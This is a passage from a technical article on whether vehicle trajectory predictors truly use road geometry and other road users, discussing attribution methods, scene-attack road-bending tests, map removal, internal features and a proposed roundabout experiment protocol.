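An engineer who wants to know what a predictor uses is like the loan applicant. Someone who wants to learn from a predictor what drivers respond to is closer to the biologist. Conditional removal may help them find possible causes of drivers' behavior, but it can't show which of several correlated candidates is the cause. Interventional removal also has a drawback, because it produces combinations that never occur, such as a car turning steadily along a straight lane.

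### Inputs that work only together

So far, each input could have produced the forecast alone, but many traffic situations need two things at once. Let h be 1 if a car is slowing and m be 1 if there is an exit beside it, and suppose that a model's score for leaving the ring is h × m. As in the earlier product example, each input gets a relevance of 1/2. Removing the exit reduces the score to 0, so this relevance doesn't mean that the map accounts for half of the score. The table compares the product with the average from the earlier example and a third score with the same relevances.

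| Score | Value at (1, 1) | Relevance of each input | Value after removing one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| h × m | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (h + m)/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| h + m − hm | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The score in the bottom row needs only one of the inputs, so removing the other does not change it. Shapley values with the same baseline are also 1/2 in all three cases, so they would not distinguish the cases either.

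*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduced integrated Hessians, which would distinguish the three scores. They would assign the pair of inputs a positive value for the first score, zero for the second and a negative value for the third.

Staying on the road is also a relation between inputs. Suppose a path runs 1 metre from the left border and 2.5 metres from the right one, and a distance counts as negative if the path is beyond that border. A model that checks whether the path is between the borders might use the smaller distance as its score, because this number is positive only between them. As in the earlier example of two speed limits, integrated gradients with a zero baseline give all the relevance to the smaller number, so the left border gets 1 and the right border gets 0. A model that uses only the distance to the left border as its score has the same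 relevances.

If the right border moves inwards until the path crosses it by half a metre, the score of the model that checks both borders drops to −0.5, while the other model's score stays at 1. Only the first model represents a lane, but both models' original relevance maps show one dark border and one blank one. Integrated Hessians would not reveal the difference either, because the second derivatives of the smaller distance are 0 wherever they exist.

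### Do predictors use other road users at all?

There is direct evidence of how closely the models' treatment of other road users matches what influences drivers. Makansi and colleagues computed Shapley values for the target's history and for its neighbours, using the forecast's error as the score. They tested several predictors, including Trajectron++ and PECNet, on two mainly pedestrian datasets, the nuScenes driving data and the movements of professional basketball players.

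On the pedestrian and driving data, the history had by far the largest value, and the neighbours' values were close to zero. A random road user added from another time or place scored about the same as a real neighbour. Trajectron++'s average error on nuScenes stayed at 0.49 when it was cut off from all neighbours. In basketball, doing so raised the average error by 36 per cent, and by 57 per cent for a version of Trajectron++ with a stronger interaction network. The models can therefore learn to use other agents when this improves their predictions.

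Makansi and colleagues connect such results to causes in the world through an idea that the economist Clive Granger published in 1969. One changing quantity influences another if its past improves the prediction of the other, beyond what the other's own past and all remaining information already provide. The argument holds under three assumptions:

- Every influence takes some time to act.
- No unobserved factor influences several of the observed quantities.
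- The prediction makes full use of the available information.

Under these assumptions, a neighbour that improves the forecast influences the target. The hardest assumption to meet in traffic is that there is no hidden common factor. If two cars slow down for the same red light and the data omit the light, each car's motion will help predict the other's, even though neither car influences the other.

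Low values are ambiguous because the model may not meet the requirement to use the information fully. A value near zero may mean that neighbours do not matter, or that the model has failed to learn that they do. Makansi and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a zero does show the model has failed if we know from other evidence that neighbours matter. Their method also removes inputs from one trained model, whereas Granger's idea calls for separate predictions with and without the information.

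None of this applies to roads. Makansi and colleagues scored the history and the neighbours but not the map, so their result doesn't show whether the same models used it. Granger's argument would not apply to a road border anyway, because a border does not change during a scene and so has no past changes from which to predict anything. One could only compare places with different borders, and those places also differ in their traffic and rules.

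### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that recent predictors do respond to neighbouring agents, but inconsistently, and that the harmful influences often cancel the helpful ones. This is more true of some models than others. The table extends the earlier comparison of QEANet and MTR to three more predictors.

| Predictor | Data | Error reduction from helpful agents | Share of it that harmful agents undo |
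|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 0.155 | 59% |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.142 | 46% |
| BeTop | Waymo, pairs of targets | 0.309 | 25% |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.174 | 3% |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.198 | 3% |

Harmful agents therefore matter a good deal on nuScenes and very little for MTR and EDA, which clearly benefit from seeing other traffic.

Cancellation cannot fully explain why Makansi and colleagues found that neighbours contributed so little. They took the value for the most helpful neighbour in each scene, which harmful neighbours cannot cancel, and it was still close to zero. A more likely reason is that the two studies tested different models on tasks of different difficulty. On nuScenes, Jost and colleagues' predictors forecast six seconds ahead and had average errors of about 1 metre, at least twice those in the earlier study. Information about neighbours can improve a hard forecast more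 than an easy one, because extending a car's past motion already works well when the forecast is easy.

Jost and colleagues also asked whether a predictor learns the same thing each time it is trained. They trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random starts and counted how many of the five models each agent helped. Repeated runs of a single trained model mostly agreed, but the pattern of agreement across the five models was close to chance. If each model's result were a coin toss, all five would agree on about 6 per cent of agents.

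We would expect this from the example with h and m, in which the random start determines how the weight is shared between two redundant inputs. But part of the disagreement can be explained without assuming that the models use agents differently. Because the score is an error, an agent counts as helpful if it moves the forecast towards the truth. Suppose a neighbour moves two models' forecasts forward by 0.2 metres. If one forecast would otherwise have been half a metre short and the other half a metre too long, the neighbour helps the first model and harms the second, although both use it in the same way. Many agents will also have effects so small that their sign means little. To show that the models reason differently, one would have to compare how each agent moves their forecasts.

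### Comparing models with human judgement

Comparing a model with drivers requires knowing which road users the drivers responded to. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge this for the validation scenes of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The labellers watched 20-second recordings from a self-driving car and marked every road user whose presence would change a human driver's behaviour in any way. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if at least one of them marked it. On average, 13 per cent of road users were classed as causal.

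These labels are informed opinions rather than experimental results. The researchers told labellers to include an agent when in doubt, and 24 per cent of the causal agents had only one vote out of five. The label "non-causal" is therefore more trustworthy than "causal".

Deleting an agent that does not influence the driver should not change the forecast. Roelofs and colleagues deleted all non-causal agents and measured the absolute change in error in each scene. Jost and colleagues repeated the test on newer models. The table gives the average change as a percentage of the original average error.

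| Predictor | Tested by | All non-causal agents deleted | As many non-causal agents as there are causal ones deleted | All causal agents deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | Roelofs and colleagues | 37.5 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| SceneTransformer | Roelofs and colleagues | 26.8 | 9.3 | 27.1 |
| Wayformer | Roelofs and colleagues | 25.7 | 10.6 | 31.1 |
| MTR | Jost and colleagues | 12.7 | not reported | 61.7 |
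| EDA | Jost and colleagues | 17.0 | not reported | 72.7 |

Removing the non-causal agents raised MultiPath++'s average error only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. This average hides most of the change in individual scenes, because the forecast improved in many and got worse in others.

All five models depend to some extent on agents that the labellers judged irrelevant, but they respond more strongly to those judged causal. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of causal and non-causal agents, deleting the causal ones changed the error two and a half to three times as much. A model that gives more weight to nearby traffic would show the same pattern, because the causal agents were on average 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for all agents. The stronger response therefore does not necessarily mean that the models have learned what influences a driver.

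The match with the labels is weak by Jost and colleagues' own measure. For MTR, causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and non-causal agents helped or harmed it about as often as chance would predict. Their conclusion that the model does not prioritise causally relevant agents is too strong, because the table shows that deleting the causal agents changed MTR's error almost five times as much as deleting all the others. Both results make sense if MTR reacts strongly to the causal agents but often in a way that does not improve the forecast. Generous labelling will also have weakened the match.

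Jost and colleagues then added a module that limits how much information about other agents reaches the rest of the network. MTR's average error fell from 0.673 to 0.664 metres, and deleting non-causal agents affected its forecasts slightly less. However, the agents that helped still differed between separately trained models, and the module did not increase the number of causal agents that improved the forecast. A predictor can become more accurate and robust without its use of agents matching the labellers' judgements any more closely.

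The Waymo labels cover only road users, and no comparable labels identify the road lines a driver responded to. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted the non-causal agents, however, some of MultiPath++'s forecasts turned right in the middle of a straight road. They suggest that the models use the positions of other road users to infer where it is possible to drive, although all of the models received a detailed map. The evidence is a few scenes chosen because the forecasts changed a lot, and the researchers also consider a simpler explanation, that nearly empty scenes are rare in the training data.

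If a model infers the course of the road from parked cars instead of the road border, a relevance map could show high relevance for the cars and low relevance for the border, while the forecast follows the street perfectly. The same model might predict a path that leaves the road where no cars are parked.

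## Which experiments show whether a predictor follows the road?

An experiment can show whether a predictor uses the road border or something that usually matches it, such as a row of parked cars, only if the two differ. The most direct way to make them differ is to bend the road ahead of the car without changing the car's past trajectory, so that the trajectory contains no information about the turn.

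### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, built this test from Argoverse recordings, and later work calls it scene attack. The software rotates the scene so that x is the distance ahead of the target car and y the distance to the side. It then shifts every map point sideways:

(x, y) → (x, y + f(x − b))

The function f is 0 for negative values and b is 5 metres, so nothing changes behind the car or in the first 5 metres ahead of it. For a single turn, f(x) = a·xᵖ up to a chosen length, after which the road continues straight in the direction it has reached. In one illustration, a = 0.002, p = 3 and the length is 10 metres, so a straight lane veers 2 metres to the side over those 10 metres and then continues at an angle of 31 degrees. Other functions produce two opposite turns in a row or a road that ripples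 like a wave. Any cars on the altered stretch shift with the road.

A real car must be able to drive the new road. Its tyres hold a bend of radius R only up to the speed

v_max = √(μgR)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ, the friction coefficient, is 0.7. In the illustration, the tightest radius is about 12.7 metres and the limit is 9.3 metres per second. If the recorded car was faster, the software slows its past track to the limit, so the history keeps its shape but not always its speed. As a check, Bahari and colleagues ran a rule-based model that steers along the lane centre within a car's physical limits. It left the road in almost none of the altered scenes, so the bends were drivable. They were not always natural, though. Few people corner at the limit of grip, and a driver who meant to take such a bend would usually have braked earlier.

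For each scene, the search tried 60 variants and kept the one that put the most predicted points off the road. The hard off-road rate is the share of scenes with at least one predicted point outside the drivable area. It rose from 1 to 66 per cent for LaneGCN, a predictor that treats lane segments as a connected graph. For two other models, it rose from 1 to 63 per cent and from 2 to 82 per cent.

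The search keeps the worst variant of each scene, so 66 per cent is the share of scenes in which at least one bend makes LaneGCN fail, not the share of bends that do. The off-road rate depends heavily on the strength of the bend. The table gives the rate at different strengths, with the angle that a single turn of the illustrated length and exponent would reach. The last column gives LaneGCN's rate after ten more rounds of training on a mixture of original and altered scenes.

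| Strength | Angle of the road after the turn | LaneGCN | LaneGCN after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 8% | 7% |
| 3 | 17° | 35% | 21% |
| 5 | 27° | 49% | 30% |
| 7 | 35° | 58% | 38% |
| 9 | 42° | 66% | 46% |

On the original scenes, both versions had an average error of 1.35 metres and a final error of 2.98 metres. Ordinary benchmark accuracy therefore did not show that one followed bends better than the other.

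Bahari and colleagues also searched public maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for places that resemble the altered roads, and found some where LaneGCN's forecast leaves the road. These are selected examples, but they show that the failure also occurs on real road layouts.

Newer predictors have the same weakness to varying degrees. Rahimi and Alahi (2024) tested Wayformer and AutoBots, a lighter transformer, in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*. Their off-road score is a distance, not a percentage. It adds up how far a path's points lie past a line just inside the edge of the drivable area, then averages the total over six paths. The scores for bent roads are averages over several kinds and strengths of bend.

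| Predictor | nuScenes, original | nuScenes, bent | Argoverse 2, original | Argoverse 2, bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBots | 1.93 | 4.69 | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Wayformer | 2.73 | 8.89 | 0.68 | 4.16 |
| Wayformer trained with an off-road penalty | 1.58 | 7.41 | 0.28 | 1.69 |

Wayformer had smaller displacement errors than AutoBots on both datasets, yet it went further off the road in all four columns. The penalty lowered Wayformer's score in every column, but on nuScenes it cut the score by 42 per cent on the original roads and by only 17 per cent on the bent ones. A model can evidently learn to avoid the edges of familiar roads without learning to follow an unfamiliar bend equally well.

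### Staying on the road by construction

Bahari and colleagues suspected that accurate predictors fail at such bends because, in most training scenes, they can predict the future from the history and hardly need the map. If that fully explained the failures, hiding the history during training should reduce them.

In *Stay on Track*, Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) trained one version of LaneGCN with the target's past hidden in half of the training examples, and another with the past removed altogether. They also trained LaneGCN on Frenet coordinates, which give each position as a distance along a lane's centreline and an offset to the side. For comparison, they included a rule with no learning that continues the car's motion at several fixed accelerations. The table gives the total probability, in per cent, that each model assigned to paths with at least one point off the road.

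| Model | Original roads | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.7 | 38.2 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| LaneGCN, history hidden half the time | 0.7 | 45.7 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| LaneGCN, no history | 1.0 | 54.7 | 68.6 | 67.8 |
| Fixed-acceleration rule | 14.5 | 58.2 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| LaneGCN in road coordinates | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Fixed-acceleration rule in road coordinates | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

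LaneGCN's predictions left the road on double turns and ripples about as often as those of a rule that uses no map. Hallgarten and colleagues noticed that the predicted paths hardly changed when the road changed. This is more direct evidence that the model neglects the road than the off-road rate is.

Hiding the history did not solve the problem. Without any history, LaneGCN's predictions still stayed on the original roads, so it must have used the map, the other cars or the coordinate axes, which point along the car's heading. What it learned from these inputs did not carry over to the bent roads, so dependence on the history can be only part of the explanation.

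Road coordinates worked, but this proves little about learning, because even the fixed-acceleration rule in the last row of the table almost never leaves the road. Every lane is straight in these coordinates, so a straight path follows the bend once the software converts it back. Hallgarten and colleagues see a better sign of understanding in a few scenes where their models turned into a branch that the software had not supplied as a centreline. Those scenes are hand-picked, but the coordinates alone would not have produced the turns.

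The same caution applies to a more recent result. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied scene attack to 100 scenes from Argoverse 2. There, 66 per cent of the paths HPTR predicted had at least one point off the road, against 1.0 per cent for the paper's own model, which uses HPTR as its backbone. HPTR's figure is not comparable with LaneGCN's identical figure, because Abouelazm and colleagues appear to count all the predicted paths in each scene, whereas Bahari and colleagues counted only LaneGCN's most probable path.

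The boundary-guided model stays on the road by construction. An algorithm first finds the left and right borders of each direction in which the car may legally drive, and samples both at matching points l_j and r_j. The network then outputs a weight w_j between 0 and 1 for each pair, which fixes a point of the path:

p_j = w_j · l_j + (1 − w_j) · r_j

Every such point lies on the line between the two borders, whatever the weight. Even random weights would give a path between the borders, though a crooked one. A final layer steers a simulated car along the path, and Abouelazm and colleagues attribute the remaining off-road points to small errors in smoothing the borders. The off-road rate of 1.0 per cent therefore measures how well the algorithm extracts borders and does not test what the network has learned, which is where to drive between them and how fast.

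To test whether a network has learned to use road geometry, we need a network that can predict off-road paths. Building in the constraint is still reasonable for an engineer who wants forecasts to stay on the road.

### Taking the map away

Removing the map, rather than bending it, can mean two different experiments. Deleting the map from a trained model's input shows how much that model depends on it. Training a new model without the map shows how much the map adds to the other inputs. In the earlier example of a model that averages a turning history and a turning lane, deleting the lane halves the forecast, but a model retrained without the lane forecasts equally well.

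Hiding the map in some training examples, as Hallgarten and colleagues did with the history, would keep an empty map from being a new kind of input at test time. But the experiment would then test a model that has learned to predict without a map.

Published comparisons are mostly between separate models. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists LaneGCN on Argoverse with an average error of 0.71 metres for the best of six paths and a final error of 1.08 metres. Without its map module, the errors are 0.79 and 1.29 metres. The paper's own predictor receives no map and reaches 0.72 and 1.13 metres, partly by predicting each car's destination and using those predictions to model how the cars will interact. This predictor cannot respond to a bend until some car has driven round it, yet its average error is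 only a centimetre higher than LaneGCN's, so average errors on this benchmark are nearly useless as evidence that a model follows the map.

Some "map-free" models still have information about the road. In *BEVTraj*, Kong, Kim and colleagues (2026) replace the stored map with a top-down representation computed from cameras and laser scanners. They first train that part of the network to label map elements, so that it encodes the fixed structure of the scene. The comparison with map-based predictors is therefore between sources of road information, and does not test whether the model needs that information.

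Kong and colleagues also tested reducing the map instead of removing it, limiting it to 30, 50 or 100 metres around the recording car. On nuScenes, Wayformer's average error for the best of ten paths fell from 1.02 to 0.99 to 0.96 metres as the map grew. On Argoverse 2 it was lowest at 50 metres. For a predictor called DeMo, the errors on Argoverse 2 were 0.60, 0.64 and 0.51 metres, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the map.

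In *Recall to Predict*, Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026) varied the number of map polylines in a predictor that retrieves typical paths from a stored collection and adjusts them to the scene.

| Map polylines | Average error, best of six | Final error, best of six | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.713 m | 1.349 m | 15.6% |
| 256 | 0.669 m | 1.244 m | 13.8% |
| 512 | 0.710 m | 1.299 m | 14.6% |

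They suggest that 512 polylines bring in distant, irrelevant geometry that dilutes the network's attention. They do not say whether they trained a separate model for each row. If they did, the table shows how much map is useful for training. If they used one model trained with 256 polylines, the other two rows may only show that it performs poorly with a number of inputs it was not trained on.

In another test, the average error rose from 0.665 to 0.725 metres when the map influenced which stored paths the model retrieved. The later stages of the model received the map in both cases, so the test shows only the effect of using the map for retrieval, not whether the map is harmful overall.

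### Removing one object at a time

Instead of the whole map, an experimenter can remove a single object and measure how far the forecast moves. *What Do They See?* does this for Alpamayo 1, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia that plans a car's own path from camera images. In each of 210 nuScenes scenes, an image generator painted out one detected object at a time and filled the gap with plausible background. The model samples several paths for each image. The effect of an object is the average distance between the mean path without it and the mean path with it:

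shift = (1/T) Σ ‖p̄_t(without) − p̄_t(with)‖

Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, compared with 0.48 for a traffic light and 0.35 for a car. Among lights whose colour the software could identify, the shift was 0.76 metres for red and 0.23 for green. These differences make sense, but the most influential object in one scene was a tennis racket.

The shift shows effects that a change in accuracy would hide. Removing the object brought the best predicted path closer to the true one in 49 per cent of cases. Among the objects whose removal shifted the forecast most, the size of the shift was almost unrelated to whether the forecast got better or worse.

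However, the ranking of objects was unstable. Across three random seeds, only 40 per cent of the objects in the top three stayed there. Alpamayo 1 also samples its paths at random, so two runs on the same unaltered image differ. A shift in the path after the image is altered is evidence of an effect only if it is larger than the distance between two such runs.

The method is easy to apply to road borders, because removing a line from a vector map doesn't require an image generator. If a predictor outputs several distinct futures, though, the mean path can fall between two plausible routes. It is better to compare each path with its counterpart for the same manoeuvre and to record changes in the probabilities separately.

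### Features inside the network

All these experiments treat the network as a closed box, but researchers might also find the road's shape in its internal activations. Motzkus and colleagues looked for interpretable features in a Wayformer with half the usual depth and width, trained jointly on four driving datasets. Their sparse autoencoder represents the encoder's output with 49,152 units, of which at most 128 are active in any scene. After training, only about 27,000 units were ever active. Replacing the encoder's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction moved the model's most probable path by 26 centimetres on average, which is modest compared with the model's average error of 135 centimetres.

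The researchers labelled each unit by hand, looking for what the scenes that activated it most strongly had in common. One unit seemed to stand for a slight right turn along the lane and another for dense traffic. A third responded to a single scenario, which they took as a sign of overfitting. Some units had no recognisable meaning.

Changing unit 6958, the left-turn feature described earlier, moved the forecasts further than changing other units did. This result does not show whether the bend of the road or the car's own rotation normally activates the unit.

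Scene attack could show whether a unit responds to the road or to the car's motion. One would bend the road in the input, keep the car's history straight and record the unit's activity. If the activity rises with the bend, the unit responds to the road. If the activity stays flat, but rises when the history turns on a straight road, the unit responds to the car's motion. A unit that represents road shape should also distinguish a gentle bend from a sharp one, a difference that the label "left turn" doesn't capture.

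A more targeted search uses a probe, a small model, usually linear, that an analyst trains to estimate a chosen quantity, such as the curvature of the lane ahead, from the network's internal numbers. On recorded scenes, a probe can estimate curvature from the car's rotation instead of the road, because cars on curved lanes are usually turning already. The analyst should therefore test it on scenes where the car's past motion and the road disagree. If the car has been driving straight and the lane ahead bends with a 40-metre radius, a probe that relies on the road should return 1/40 per metre, and one that relies on the car's rotation should return 0.

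Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is present. Testing whether the forecast depends on it requires changing the internal numbers in the direction the probe uses and checking whether the path bends accordingly. A negative result at one place in the network is also weak evidence. In Alpamayo 1, about 17 per cent of the object removals barely changed the signal that the language model passes to the part that plans the path, but substantially changed the final forecast.

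### A protocol for one roundabout scene

Suppose a car approaches a roundabout at 5 metres per second. Its past track is straight, and 5 metres ahead the entry starts to curve right with a radius of 15 metres. No other car is on the stretch ahead. A VectorNet trained at this site predicts that in three seconds the car will be 3.2 metres to the right of its present line, as the curve requires. Integrated gradients is applied to this sideways distance, with the same scene but a straightened entry as the baseline. On the relevance map, the right-hand border is dark and the other lines are pale.

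The relevance map suggests that the model infers the curve from the right-hand border alone, but at least two other explanations are possible. The model may use all the lines to keep to the middle of the lane, even though the relevance is concentrated on one of them. Or it may recognise the place from the road map and have learned that cars turn right there, whatever the exact shape of the road. The model cannot simply be extrapolating the car's past motion, because that would have predicted a straight path.

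Before running anything, the analyst writes down what each hypothesis predicts. The table gives the expected movement of the endpoint to the right.

| Change to the scene | Uses the right-hand border alone | Keeps to the middle of the lane | Remembers the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines of the entry bend 1 m further right | about 1 m | about 1 m | about 0 |
| Only the right-hand border bends 1 m further right | about 1 m | about 0.5 m | about 0 |
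| Right-hand border deleted | large change, direction uncertain | small change | small change |
| A border on the far side of the ring moves 1 m | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Bending the whole entry tests whether the model uses the road or has memorized the site. Moving the one border distinguishes between the other two hypotheses. Moving the far border is a control, and any resulting shift in the prediction shows how strongly the model reacts to irrelevant changes. Deletion is the least reliable of the four experiments because a road with a missing border is unfamiliar to the model. Unlike the insertion and deletion tests described earlier, this protocol does not depend on deletion.

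A driver should still be able to take the changed road. Bending the entry by 1 metre at the endpoint tightens its radius from 15 to about 11 metres. A car travelling at 5 metres per second then needs a sideways acceleration of 2.3 metres per second squared, a third of the limit used in scene attack. The border moves only outwards, because moving it inwards by a metre would leave little room for a car in a 3.5-metre lane.

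It helps to test two sizes of change, 0.5 and 1 metre, and divide the endpoint's movement by the border's. A ratio that stays the same at both sizes is more convincing than one large jump. Bending the whole entry in either direction at both sizes takes four runs. The right-hand border and the far border take two runs each, and the deletion and the unaltered scene take one each, for a total of ten.

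A trained VectorNet gives the same forecast every time it runs on the same scene, so repeating the experiment over seeds means retraining the model from different random starting weights. Testing five models takes 50 runs after training. The analyst also computes a relevance map for each model, since the border may be dark in some maps and pale in others.

Choosing the cut-off in advance prevents it from being adjusted to fit the results. When only the right-hand border moves, the ratio should be near 1 if the model follows that border and near 0.5 under the closest rival hypothesis, that it keeps to the middle of the lane. A reasonable cut-off is therefore 0.75. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side of it, all five would exceed it in only 1 case out of 32. If three models follow the border and two keep to the middle of the lane, the dark border in the relevance map reflects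 a particular training run, and another copy of the same network may use the road differently.
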